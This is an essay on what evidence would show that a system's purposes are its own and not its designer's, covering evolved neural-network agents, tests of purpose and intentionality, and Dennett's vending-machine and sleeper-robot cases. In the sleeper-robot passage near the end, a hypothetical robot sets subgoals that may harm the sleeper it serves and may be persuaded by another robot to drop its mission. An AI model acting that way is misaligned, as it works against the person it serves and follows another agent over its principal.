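# What evidence would show that a system's purposes arose from its own history and not from its programmer's design

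## The question and the argument for asking about origins

Some machines behave purposively, meaning that they reach the same end in different circumstances by varying their means. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees on both mild and freezing nights by running the furnace longer when more heat escapes. A guided missile turns when its target turns. A chess program plays for checkmate and picks different moves against different opponents. The ends of all these machines came from the people who had them built. An engineer wanted a steady temperature, an army wanted to hit aircraft, and a programmer wanted to win at chess.

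It is less clear what would make such a purpose the machine's own, and what evidence could show that it was. The psychologist John S. Watson (not the behaviourist John B. Watson) argued in *The elementary nature of purposive behavior* (2005) that one must know where a system came from and what changed it afterwards, as well as observe its behaviour.

### Purpose and aboutness

Purposive devices are old. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback control, quotes a 1624 report that the inventor Cornelis Drebbel had made a furnace able to hold a fire at any desired heat. A general definition of what such devices have in common came much later, from work done during the Second World War. *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts how the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried and failed to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns, which was meant to calculate from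 tracking data where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The work led Wiener to think of purpose as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between the present state and an intended one.

Wiener and Bigelow worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to turn this idea into a classification of behaviour. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called an act purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target qualifies, and they described machines of this sort as "intrinsically purposeful". A clock does not qualify, because its movement does not tend towards any final condition, even though somebody designed it for a purpose. A gun does not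 qualify either, because a person can fire it at a target or at random.

By "intrinsically" they meant that the goal-seeking is part of how the torpedo works, whereas with a gun the gunner does the seeking. In Watson's sense of the word, the torpedo's purpose is not intrinsic, because weapons designers put it there. *The Engineering of Purpose* also quotes a later paper in which Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. It may make no difference to that analysis, but it plainly matters when we ask whose purpose it is. The human driver wants to hit the man, but with the automatic car we have to look for the person who wants to.

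A purpose is directed at something, and philosophers call directedness in general intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of mental states to be about things, properties or states of affairs, or to stand for them. The word is a little misleading because it covers beliefs (such as the belief that a shop is shut), hopes and hatreds as well as intentions. The object of a mental state need not exist. Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987) gives the example of wanting a two-ton diamond. In Watson's usage, "purposive" stresses the end state of a piece of behaviour, and "intentional" stresses the state of the actor that started it.

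Things other than minds can be about something. *Intentionality* (Speaks 2007) mentions names, the lines on a street map and the needle of a fuel gauge. But the needle is about the petrol in the tank only because people built the gauge to show it and read it that way. This is derived intentionality, which a thing has only because its makers or users have purposes. Intrinsic intentionality belongs to the system itself. Some authors call it "original" intentionality, which Speaks defines as intentionality that cannot be explained in terms of other intentional phenomena. The blue line on a map really does represent a river, even though it represents something only because of people.

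Dennett and Haugeland apply the distinction to computers in steps. A printed encyclopedia contains information only insofar as people designed it for their use. If its contents are put into a computer that answers typed questions, naive users may feel that they are communicating with another person, but the machine is still a tool, and people gave it its one goal of answering correctly. A chess computer looks more independent because its goal is to defeat its user. Some of its internal states are about the position on the board, and some of its processes are about possible continuations of the game. On the view they describe, however, its goal is still "artificial, derived". They call this view a persuasive theme and "not really an argument", and Dennett goes on to reject the distinction for human minds as well as machines.

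The philosopher John Searle accepts it. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) explains that people naturally say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature because "our tools are extensions of our purposes". He considers this a metaphor that no program could by itself make literally true.

### Watson's argument

Watson starts from the same machines. His argument, set out in steps, is this:

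1. Behaviour can meet the tests of purpose, such as reaching one end by different routes, and an observer can check whether it does.
2. A machine can meet those tests by carrying out a purpose of its designer or programmer, as a thermostat, a self-guided missile or a chess computer does.
3. Meeting the tests therefore leaves open whose purpose it is. Anyone who wants to call the purpose intrinsic needs further evidence that it arose from the system's own nature and was not "imported ready made" from an external source. Getting that evidence requires knowing something about the system's origin and any later transformation of it.
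4. If a capacity emerges from the effects of an agent's own dealings with its environment, nobody imported it ready-made.
5. In artificial life experiments, researchers can observe a capacity emerging in this way.
6. So when an agent in such an experiment meets the tests, and its capacity emerged in this way, there is a basis for calling its purpose intrinsic.

Watson's phrase "a basis" is cautious. Most of the argument is about what an observer has to find out before attributing a purpose to the system itself. The claim about emergence instead specifies what sort of origin would count. It also makes whether a purpose is "intrinsic" depend on the system's history. Two agents with the same internal structure could differ in whether their purposes were intrinsic, if one had evolved and a programmer had written the other.

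Watson bases the claim on a loop between behaviour and experience. Once an agent's life begins, its behaviour determines what it encounters, and those encounters are the source of any adaptive change, either in that agent or in later generations. An agent that tends to turn left will encounter different things from one that goes straight on, and will do better or worse as a result. The thermostat's rule for switching on the furnace, by contrast, was complete before the thermostat had ever been in a room.

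Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes, including evolution, in computer programs and other made systems. The American computer scientist Christopher Langton named the field in 1986. Its researchers call any system that senses an environment and acts in it an "agent", without implying that it has a mind. *Generative models of living development*, a paper on the field's aims, distinguishes this usage from "genuine agency", which it reserves for systems with a first-person perspective. According to the paper, behavioural performance alone cannot establish genuine agency. Watson agrees that performance is not enough, but he wants a history added to it.

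To evolve agents in a computer, an experimenter fills a simulated world with agents that are each controlled by a neural network. The network is a set of simple units joined by connections, and the strengths of these connections, called weights, determine how the agent moves in response to what it senses. The weights start out random, so most agents do badly at first. The experimenter scores every agent by a rule called the fitness function. The program then copies the best scorers with small random changes (mutations), discards the rest, and repeats the process with the copies. After many rounds, the surviving networks have weights that earn high scores, although nobody chose those weights.

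Watson's example of a purpose emerging in this way comes from *Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks* (Nolfi, Elman and Parisi, 1994). He reports that after only a hundred generations, the agents efficiently pursued benefits and avoided harms wherever they were placed in a world where both were randomly scattered. Watson's own experiment ran for 4,000 generations and gave the agents a problem that required memory. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, the Kempner Institute's account of recent Harvard research, describes grid worlds of this kind that support tens of thousands of agents over millions of time steps.

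These experiments matter to the argument because they can leave records. A system's provenance is the part of its history that someone can document, from its origin through every later change that shaped its present capacities. The term is not Watson's, but it describes what he asks for. A thermostat's provenance leads back to a designer's drawing that already contains the switching rule. An evolved agent's provenance could consist of the random starting networks and every mutation, score and parent, which a reader could search for the point at which the agents began to head for benefits. Watson concedes that the requirement to document provenance "might seem a daunting" one for biological objects.

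### Mechanism, goal and standard

The claim that a purpose arose from a system's own history may concern the origin of the system's mechanism, its goal or its standard of success. The mechanism is the parts and connections that produce the behaviour. The goal is the end state on which the behaviour converges. The standard of success determines which outcomes count as achievements and which as failures. Evidence about the origin of one need not be evidence about the origin of the others.

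A household thermostat's mechanism, goal and standard of failure all come from outside the device, though not all from the same person. An engineer designed the mechanism, and whoever turned the dial set the goal of 20 degrees. If the room stays at 17, that is a failure because the people in the house wanted it warmer.

A device's goal is easy to confuse with the standard for judging it, because the two coincide when the device works well. They differ when something goes wrong. A heat-seeking missile that follows a decoy flare adjusts its course as well as ever, and its behaviour converges on the flare, but it has failed by the standard of the people who fired it at an aircraft.

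The standard can also change when somebody selects the same, unchanged mechanism for a different purpose. Dennett and Haugeland describe an American vending machine that goes into a certain internal state when it accepts a U.S. quarter. Panama's quarter-balboa coins, struck in American mints from the same stock, put the machine into the same state. In the United States, accepting a balboa is a mistake. If a soft-drink company in Panama chooses the machine for its ability to detect balboas, Dennett thinks that accepting a balboa becomes correct and accepting a U.S. quarter becomes the mistake. If the machine had arrived in Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a balboa would mean nothing.

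*Fully Autonomous AI*, a philosophical paper, describes a common use of "autonomy" in which an agent has a fixed goal, or "utility function", and people evaluate its actions against that goal. Philosophers generally mean something stronger, the capacity to decide one's own goal. A system could have great freedom in how it pursues a goal and still have none in choosing that goal.

The answers are mixed for evolved agents. Nobody wrote the weights in Watson's agents, so there is a good case that the mechanism came from the evolutionary process. The goal, meaning what the agents' movements converge on, also took shape over the generations, since at the start they converged on nothing in particular. But Watson chose to score agents by the number of benefits they consumed minus the number of harms, and that score determined which agents reproduced. The step about emergence in his argument is worded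 in terms of a capacity, so it bears most directly on the mechanism. The questions about the goal and the score need separate evidence.

### Selection history and learning history

"History" is ambiguous too. It can mean a system's selection history, the generations of variation and differential reproduction that led to it, or its learning history, the changes that the individual system underwent through its own experience. Watson's argument allows for both, since he writes of adaptive change "within a lifetime and/or across evolutionary generations".

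A single agent can evolve to do one task and learn to do another. In the simulations of Nolfi and colleagues, the population evolved to find food. Each network also learned during its life to predict the food's next position from the food's present position and the movement the network was about to make. An agent's ability to reach food and its ability to predict where food will be could thus have separate sources. In *Learning and Evolution*, Nolfi and Floreano distinguish studies that combined evolution and learning to improve performance from studies that did so to gain insight into living organisms.

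"Its own" means something different in each of the two histories. A learning agent is changed by its own experience, whereas selection doesn't require any agent to change during its life. Watson's program mutated a network by picking a few connections at random and randomly strengthening or weakening them. The parent's experience in its environment affected whether it became a parent, but not which connections changed. An evolved agent is therefore shaped mostly by the interactions that its ancestors, and the agents they outcompeted, had with the environment.

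To document a learning history, a researcher needs records of one system's states over time and the experiences that changed them. To document a selection history, they need records of parentage, mutations and scores across whole generations. These must include the agents that left no offspring, because without them nobody can tell what selection favoured.

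## Behavioural tests of purpose and the experiment that applied them

Before asking where a system's purpose came from, we need to establish that the system behaves purposively. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists disagreed about whether any observation could establish this. Radical behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by the present stimulus and the history of past associations, and gave anticipated future events no role. William McDougall and Edward Tolman accepted much of the behaviourists' method but argued that a mental representation of a goal could influence an animal with enough cognitive capacity. Watson drew on their work, and on later psychology and philosophy, for five criteria. Equifinality, persistence and rationality are criteria of purpose, while equi-origin and aboutness are criteria of intention and are harder to meet.

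### Criteria of purpose

Equifinality is the technical term for reaching the same end by different means. For example, a commuter who takes the train home on most days might cycle home during a rail strike.

The psychologist Fritz Heider noticed that a constant end state is not enough to show purpose. A marble thrown into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever it lands, and a swinging pendulum settles at its lowest point. Heider classed these as impersonal causation. Explaining where the marble ends up requires the whole physical system, including the slope of the bowl and the pull of gravity. In personal causation, the individual's present disposition explains the end state. The commuter gets home because she is trying to, not because the layout of the streets takes her there.

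An observer can often tell purposeful movement from purposeless movement by putting an obstacle in the way. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl stops against a ridge glued across its path, whereas a dog heading for its dish goes round a fence. The test can mislead, though, because a creature may be pursuing an end but lack the means to get past a particular obstacle. A fly, for example, will beat against a closed window when the one beside it is open.

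Persistence, or what Tolman called "persistence until", means that the behaviour continues until the individual reaches the goal. Someone who has lost her keys searches her coat, her bag and the kitchen drawer, and stops when she finds them. Her stopping is also evidence, since it shows which of the things she came across she was looking for. People do sometimes give up, and Watson says only that behaviour persists in this way "under most circumstances".

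Rationality means that the individual generally picks the most efficient, least risky and quickest available way to reach a goal. A driver hurrying to a hospital takes the short road, or the long one if the short one is flooded. Daniel Dennett made this principle central to his account of when we should attribute intentions, and the psychologist György Gergely and his colleagues used it to study when infants attribute purposes to objects. Its drawback as a test is that an observer must assume what the goal is before judging efficiency. For example, a detour looks irrational until we learn that the driver also had to collect a patient.

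### Criteria of intention

Watson thinks that to call an act intentional, we must also assume that the individual would have acted differently in identical circumstances if its intention had been different. He calls this equi-origin. For example, a woman walks past the same bakery at eight every morning and goes in on the days when she is hungry. The street and the smell of bread are the same each day, so the difference in what she does must come from her. Courts rely on a similar idea when they hold people responsible for acts they would not have performed without intending to.

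Outside a laboratory, the same situation never recurs exactly, so it is hard to be sure that only the person has changed. In a simulation, an experimenter can return an agent to the same cell of the same grid, facing the same way, and change only the state of its network.

Behaviour that is purposive and also shows equi-origin has what Watson calls weak intentionality. If we read the criterion generously, even a thermostat meets it. In a room at 19 degrees, a thermostat runs the furnace when its dial is set to 20 and leaves it off when the dial is set to 18, so the situation is the same and the act differs with an inner state. Watson asks for a different "cognitive state", and one may well deny that a dial setting is cognitive, but the thermostat's behaviour can't settle that question.

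Strong intentionality also requires aboutness, which means that the inner difference that changes the act must be a difference in how the agent represents its goal. Watson illustrates this with a test that the psychologist Jean Piaget devised for infants. An adult shows an infant an attractive toy and then covers it with a cloth or a cup. Young infants don't try to get the toy and behave as if it had ceased to exist. At about eight months, in what Piaget called stage IV of object permanence, infants begin to remove the cover.

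An infant might remove a cup because it likes cups, so the tester also presents the cup when no toy has gone under it. If the infant lifts the cup only after seeing it placed over the toy, the cup cannot be the attraction. The infant sees an upturned cup in both cases when it reaches, so only something it has retained from a few seconds earlier can account for the difference. Watson writes that "the approach is to the occluder but about the goal."

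The test shows that a memory of the toy's disappearance guides the reaching, but it doesn't show much about how rich that memory is. An infant could pass by picturing the toy in detail or by remembering only that this cup is worth lifting for now. Watson requires only "some level of representation" of the goal, and the less representation that takes, the simpler a system could be and still pass.

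### The experiment

Nolfi and colleagues evolved benefit-seeking agents that, like those in earlier work by Parisi, Cecconi and Nolfi (1990), already seemed to meet the criteria of purpose. Nolfi and colleagues' networks had four hidden nodes (units between the sensors and the motors) and two recurrent motor nodes. Watson wanted to know whether intentionality would also evolve, and how little structure it would need.

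His world was a grid of 10 by 10 cells that wrapped round, so an agent stepping over one edge came back at the opposite edge. Each agent was alone in the grid. It started in a random cell, facing a random direction, with 30 containers scattered at random over the other 99 cells. Each container held either a benefit or a harm and did not move. When the agent entered a container's cell, the container vanished and the program recorded that the agent had consumed the contents.

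The first agents had a single sensory node, which registered only the cell the agent was standing on, so they could not detect anything ahead of them. Two motor nodes controlled movement. If both were active, the agent stepped forward one cell. If only one was active, it turned 45 degrees left or right, depending on which. If neither was active, it stayed put.

Mutation could add sensors, hidden nodes and memory nodes. The first added sensor registered the cell one step in front, the second registered the cell two steps in front, and so on. Each memory node stored the activity of a hidden node and fed it back into the network one moment later. Later mutations could remove any of these additions.

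The containers served the same function as Piaget's cup. An empty cell gave a sensor reading of 0, and a cell with a container gave a reading of 1. The agent could sense a container's contents only briefly, when the container was two steps ahead. If the agent then stepped forward, the container was directly ahead and gave a reading of 1 whether it held a benefit or a harm. To enter containers that held benefits and avoid those that held harms, the agent had to use what it had sensed a moment before.

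Watson started with 100 agents and gave each a life of 200 time units, compared with 5,000 in the work of Nolfi and colleagues. The best 20 in each generation became parents, and each had five offspring. Mutation altered about 5% of each offspring's connections and could add or remove one or two nodes of a type.

Watson had designed the program to allow hidden and memory nodes, and he anticipated the objection that this made the exercise trivial. He replied that inserting a memory node does not give an agent a working memory. A new node has random connections and may be useless or harmful. The agent remembers something only if the weights around the node come to make the agent's movements depend on what the node stored, and mutation and selection produced those weights.

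By generation 300, all the selected agents behaved purposively. By generation 4,000, 90% passed a test of purposive intentionality based on Piaget's criteria for stage IV. In an additional test of these agents, 67% behaved in a way consistent with an intention "about" the contents of the container. More than half of the successful agents had only one hidden node and one memory node. Watson concluded that purposive and intentional behaviour requires only minimal neural complexity, contrary to the common assumption that it needs a fairly elaborate mind and must have appeared late in evolution.

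The drop from 90% to 67% shows that an agent could search in the way the Piaget-based test demanded and still fail a stricter test of what the search was about. The behaviour of two-thirds of the agents was "consistent with" the hypothesis that they represented the contents, but other hypotheses could fit it equally well.

The success of so small a network is less surprising given how little the task requires. An agent approaching a container head-on has to remember one fact, benefit or harm, for the time it takes to move one step, and a single memory node can hold that. The figures therefore suggest that if the five criteria capture what intentionality is, a very small network can have it. A reader who finds it absurd to credit one hidden node and one memory node with an intention can instead conclude that the criteria are too easy to meet.

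### What behaviour leaves open

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, gave a general argument that no behavioural test can be sufficient. He was writing about intelligence, by which he meant roughly the possession of thought or reason, and arguing against the Turing test. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in other rooms and tries to tell which is which.

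Block began by strengthening the test, because it depends on a human judge and people are easily fooled. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about 200 lines imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and returning stock replies, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removed the judge. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define a sensible reply without relying on the idea of intelligence. Conversational intelligence would then be the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make.

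Block's counterexample is a machine with a table of all possible conversations up to some fixed length, such as an hour. At each turn, the machine looks up the conversation so far and types the reply that comes next. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had described a machine of this kind in 1956. Nobody could build one, because the table would be astronomically large, but the argument requires only that such a machine be possible in principle. The machine has the full capacity to reply sensibly, but all it does is look up replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

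Psychologism does not imply that every intelligent being must work as we do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and contribute to our journals, but whose psychology turns out to run on different principles. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from that difference that they were not intelligent. He claims that some ways of producing the behaviour, including table look-up, rule out intelligence. A critic has replied that the look-up machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. If so, the machine example does not support psychologism.

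Watson's grid would need a far smaller table. For an agent with sensors for its own cell and the two cells ahead, a list giving one movement for each combination of present and previous readings would fit on a few sheets of paper. An agent controlled by that list could avoid harmful containers as reliably as an evolved one. At this scale, Block's contrast between thinking and looking things up is much weaker, because a network with one memory node is little more than a compact way of writing such a list. A programmer could also have filled in the list by hand, so the agent's movements alone do not settle Watson's question about origins.

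Behaviour can also fail to show what the goal is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines recent attempts to measure goal-directedness in AI systems. Under a measure proposed by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it is maximising that outcome. Their example is a mouse in a maze with cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard remove the cheese, so no route is better than any other, and a mouse wandering at random does as well as one that is searching. MacDermott's measure gives the wandering mouse a score of zero, but zero is also the highest score any mouse could get in that maze. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, random movement again succeeds as well as determined pursuit.

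The black hole example makes the same point as Heider's bowl. A test of purpose is informative only if the system can reach the goal but could also miss it. Watson's grid meets this condition because an agent moving at random would run into harms as well as benefits.

A harder problem is how finely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and many experiments will not distinguish these goals. Rajcic and Søgaard add the case of a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. The same problem may apply to Watson's agents. An agent that pursued benefits would make the same moves as one that pursued any container with a certain reading at two steps, as long as that reading reliably indicated a benefit. Secretly swapping the contents after the agent had sensed them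 would not distinguish the two. Both would walk into the harm, since the agent pursuing benefits would have been deceived.

There is also a limit to what we can infer about mechanism from behaviour, which researchers found when they evolved pairs of simulated agents to find each other on a circular track. Each agent could sense only whether it was touching something, which might be a fixed object, the other agent, or a "shadow" that copied the other agent's movements at a fixed distance. Psychologists had already run the experiment with blindfolded people, who moved a cursor along a virtual tape and felt a tap on the finger at each contact. Selection favoured simulated agents that stayed close together, and the researchers eventually pruned the evolved network to three nodes.

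In a typical run, the agents left the fixed objects after the third contact but stayed with each other. The third contact with a fixed object lasted 116 time steps. The third contact between the agents lasted only 56, because they were moving in opposite directions. This suggested that the agents told the two apart by the length of the contact, and the researchers tested the idea by intervening:

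- They shrank the fixed object just before the third contact, which cut the contact to 101 steps. The agents now failed to leave and went on moving back and forth around their fixed objects.
- They enlarged the agents just before their third contact with each other, which lengthened it to 108 steps. The agents now drifted apart.

Both results pointed to a cut-off at about 105 steps. The researchers drew a circuit that would behave this way, with one component adding up the input and another comparing the total with a threshold. Then they looked at a run in which the agents had parted after 64 steps of contact, although according to the circuit they should have stayed together.

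The researchers analysed the network and found nothing that measured time or compared it with a threshold. With the touch signal off, the network tended towards a state that moved the agent one way, and with the signal on, it tended towards a state that moved the agent back. How quickly it switched depended on the state earlier contacts had left it in, so contacts of the same length could have different effects. The agents' partners were also part of the explanation. When the researchers crossed the wires so that each agent received the other's touch signals, the average score was still 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

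The behavioural tests in this case were good, and they correctly showed that the agents were sensitive to the length of a contact. The error was to infer from this sensitivity that the agents had a component for detecting it. The same caution applies to the 67% of Watson's agents that passed the test of aboutness. Their behaviour is good evidence that what they sensed earlier affected what they did later, but much weaker evidence that some part of the network stood for the contents of the container.

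### An internal check on aboutness

Goals are not easy to find inside the network, though looking there is the obvious remedy. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard attribute this to the many arrangements of weights that can carry out the same task, and hold that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Their experiment shows only that these classifiers could not identify a goal from the weights of an idle network, without information about its surroundings. An investigator can also record a network's internal activity while it is acting and compare that with what is happening around it.

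In *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2013) devised a measure that makes this comparison. They define representation as the information an agent's internal states contain about relevant features of the environment, beyond what its sensors contain at the time. The last condition excludes a digital camera, for example. The pattern in its memory closely matches the scene, but is fully determined by the light on its sensor, and the camera has learned nothing that will affect what it does next.

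The measure uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H of a variable is the uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The information that two variables share is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

I(X : Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Now let E be the state of the environment, S the state of the agent's sensors and M the state of the rest of its network. Marstaller and colleagues define the amount of representation, R, as

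R = H(E : M | S) = I(E : M) − I(E : M : S)

In words, R is the information that the environment and the inner states share, minus the part that the sensors share with both. An equivalent form is easier to calculate by hand:

R = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

This quantity is how much an observer's uncertainty about the environment falls when they can see the agent's inner states as well as its sensors.

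Watson's experiment is older than the measure, but his grid can illustrate it. Suppose a container directly in front of an agent is as likely to hold a benefit as a harm. The sensor reads 1 in either case, so someone who sees only the sensor has 1 bit of uncertainty about the contents. If the agent's memory node is always on after it has sensed a benefit and always off after a harm, anyone who sees the node knows the contents, and R is 1 bit. If the node only copies the current sensor reading, R is 0. If the node is right nine times out of ten, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits and R is about 0.53 bits.

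Any measure of aboutness ought to allow for misrepresentation, as the imperfect node illustrates. One time in ten the node is on in front of a harm, and it is natural to say that the agent misrepresents the container. Marstaller and colleagues want their definition to allow for this, since in their view a representation can be wrong, whereas sensor readings always correlate truthfully with the environment.

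They tested the measure on agents that evolved to catch falling blocks. An agent moved along the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid. Blocks fell diagonally towards it one at a time, and it had to catch those two cells wide and avoid those four cells wide. It had four upward-looking sensors with a blind gap in the middle, so most sensor patterns were consistent with a small block, a large one or none. No single reading showed which way a block was moving, so the agent had to combine readings from at least two moments. As in Watson's grid, it could not succeed without memory.

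Marstaller and colleagues evolved two types of network: artificial neural networks and what they call Markov brains, whose nodes are connected through small logic gates. Each network had 16 nodes and wiring that could evolve. They ran evolution 200 times for each type, over 10,000 generations, and measured R in the best final agent and its ancestors. R rose over the generations in both types. It was also higher when they compared the inner states with the environment one or two steps earlier, as one would expect if the networks were storing the recent past.

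The Markov brains did better at the task. In 18 of the 200 runs, they evolved to get all 80 possible starting situations right, while the best neural networks got 77 right. Across the runs, Markov brains with more representation tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the neural networks showed no significant correlation (−0.10). Marstaller and colleagues suspect that neural networks have more difficulty forming memories because their units can only add up inputs and squash the total.

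The correlation may also be missing because of how the experimenters set up the measure. The falling-block world can be in 1,600 different states, which Marstaller and colleagues reduced to four yes-or-no features: whether any sensor was active, whether the block was to the left or the right, whether it was small or large, and which way it was moving. They acknowledge that they chose the features they believed to be important. If a network kept track of some other feature, such as a combination of position and time, R could miss much of what the network represented. A low R therefore means that a network represents little about the four chosen features, though it may still represent a good deal about others.

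A high value can also mislead, because R measures only correlation. A memory node could record the contents of every container perfectly without the network using it. To find out whether a node matters, an experimenter can fix it permanently on or off and see whether the agent's score drops, a procedure Marstaller and colleagues describe for identifying inert nodes. They also found that networks usually spread a feature over several nodes, so disabling one may have only a partial effect.

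Using these methods together on an agent like Watson's would make a stronger case than behaviour alone. R could show that the memory node carried information about the container's contents that the sensors no longer supplied, and fixing the node could show that the agent's choices depended on it. Neither result would depend on how the node got there. R is calculated from the states of the environment, the sensors and the network, so a copy of the evolved agent wired by hand would have the same value.

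## When a purpose counts as derived from a designer

A hand-wired copy of an evolved agent would differ from the original only in where its purposes came from. Watson treats a purpose as derived when it comes from an external source, and contrasts an evolved capacity with one that comes from a "similar capacity possessed by the programmer".

An external source can't be enough to make a purpose derived. Suppose a father who wants a musician in the family sends his daughter to piano lessons, and ten years later she practises every evening because she loves it. Her wish to play has an external source, as the thermostat's 20-degree setting does, but most people would call the wish her own. We therefore need to know how much a source must contribute before a purpose counts as derived. Daniel Dennett's answer starts with a vending machine.

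### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, gives the full version of the case of the American vending machine that is moved to Panama. He calls the machine's coin tester a "two-bitser", after the American slang for a quarter, and labels its accepting state Q. Quarters put it into state Q, and so do certain worthless metal discs, or slugs. Physics explains both responses equally well, so nothing in the mechanism makes one right and the other wrong. Accepting a slug is a mistake only because the people who designed, built, own and use the machine want it to accept quarters.

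The machine also accepts quarter-balboas. Suppose it ends up in Panama after ten years of service, and somebody inserts its first quarter-balboa. Dennett, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, counts this as a correct detection if the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine to accept these coins, but not if the machine arrived through a shipping error. Even after such an error, later acceptances can count as correct once somebody notices that the machine accepts quarter-balboas and starts using it for that purpose.

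Dennett also considers a machine that carries a trace of its own past, a counter that stands at 1,435,792 when the machine leaves the United States and that nobody resets. In his view, the franchise-holder's choice still determines the machine's purpose, and the first balboa is a correct detection whatever the counter reads. An engineer who took the machine apart would find only the counter to distinguish it from one built to order for Panama. The useful evidence is outside the machine, in something like a purchase order or a shipping record.

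Dennett points out later in the paper that such records have limits. Someone trying to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight, and the franchise-holder may be a fool. He concludes that what an object does well is a more reliable guide to its function than its design history, meaning that it better predicts which descriptions of the object will go on being useful. This test doesn't settle the coin tester's function, because the device detects quarters and balboas equally well.

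Few philosophers would object to this as an account of vending machines. When Dennett first proposed a coin tester as an example, in a discussion in 1985, Jerry Fodor immediately replied that it was irrelevant because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Philosophers disagree about whether the same account applies to people. Dennett imagines that somebody takes a man called Jones to a planet whose "schmorses" look just like horses. When Jones sees one, he goes into the state he is usually in when he sees a horse. Fodor, Searle and others think there is a fact about whether Jones mistakenly believes he is seeing a horse or correctly believes he is seeing a schmorse, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks that the rules for interpreting the coin tester also apply to Jones, and that there is no deeper fact beyond them.

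### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett describes a robot to show why people should be treated like coin testers. Someone who wants to see the 25th century decides to enter a capsule that will keep them alive but unconscious until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for four centuries, and the sleeper can't rely on distant descendants to provide them. A fixed installation could not move if someone built a motorway through its site, so the sleeper has a giant robot made to carry the capsule around.

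The sleeper can't steer, so the robot has to make its own plans. It must find energy, avoid danger, and work out when to cooperate with other robots carrying their own sleepers. It will set itself subsidiary goals, some of which may take a century to reach, and some may even harm the sleeper. For example, another robot might persuade it to give up its mission for a different one.

Dennett's argument from the robot to us has three premises:

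1. The robot's purposes are only derived, however capable it is, because it exists to serve the sleeper's purposes. Anyone who holds that no artefact can have more than derived intentionality has to accept this.
2. Natural selection built us in a similar way. We are, in Richard Dawkins's phrase, "survival machines" for our genes, and we exist because bodies like ours preserved them.
3. Building by natural selection does not differ from building by engineers in any way that affects whether the resulting purposes are derived.

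It follows that if the robot's purposes are only derived, so are ours. Dennett accepts this and calls human intentionality "highly derived".

Someone who finds the conclusion absurd can instead reject the first premise and allow that the robot has purposes of its own. That would still partly vindicate Dennett, whose opponents deny that any artefact could have them. The philosopher Fred Dretske partly agreed, allowing that a robot could acquire original purposes through learning. Dennett replied that selection can do over the lifetime of a species whatever learning can do in an individual's lifetime.

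In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) says he was surprised that philosophers dismissed the second premise as too radical, because he regards the biology as uncontroversial. Bodies are products of a process that tracks the "interests" of genes in the first instance, and biologists disagree only about how important that is.

Dennett's quotation marks around "interests" are a reason to doubt the third premise. The sleeper really wants to reach 2401, but genes don't want anything. Dennett admits this, and he also admits that selection has no foresight and represents nothing. He answers that selection can still favour a feature for one effect rather than another. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because of their rhythm, so we have hearts for a reason, even though nobody had that reason in mind. He compares this to the franchise-holder choosing a machine for its response to balboas.

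Natural selection can explain how a heart has a function that nobody gave it, but this doesn't establish that the function is derived. A fuel gauge has a derived purpose because its makers already had a purpose and passed it on. If selection has no purposes, it has none to pass on, and one could say that the heart's function is original. Dennett prefers to treat selection itself as the source, and says that if any intentionality is original, it is natural selection's. A person could accept all of his biology and still place the source in the organism. Fitch, in *Nano-intentionality*, places it in living cells that have a nucleus, which can rearrange their own structure in response to damage or the location of nutrients. Selection produced that ability too, so Fitch's proposal will satisfy only those who think a source without purposes cannot make a purpose derived.

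Our purposes can be derived in Dennett's sense without matching any purpose of their source. A woman who takes a vow of celibacy is working against the interests of her genes, and Dennett agrees that we can ignore those interests and choose our own highest good. The robot, too, can work against the sleeper. Derivation in this sense is very different from Watson's idea of a purpose imported ready made.

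For Dennett, a purpose can also belong to an individual in the sense that the individual understands it. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is to remove rivals for its adoptive parents' attention, but the chick doesn't know this. A cold-blooded human murderer knows what he is doing and why. Dennett holds that the two differ in degree, in how far they understand the reasons for their behaviour, and that both owe their abilities to selection. Evidence that a system understood its purpose would therefore not show that the purpose was underived.

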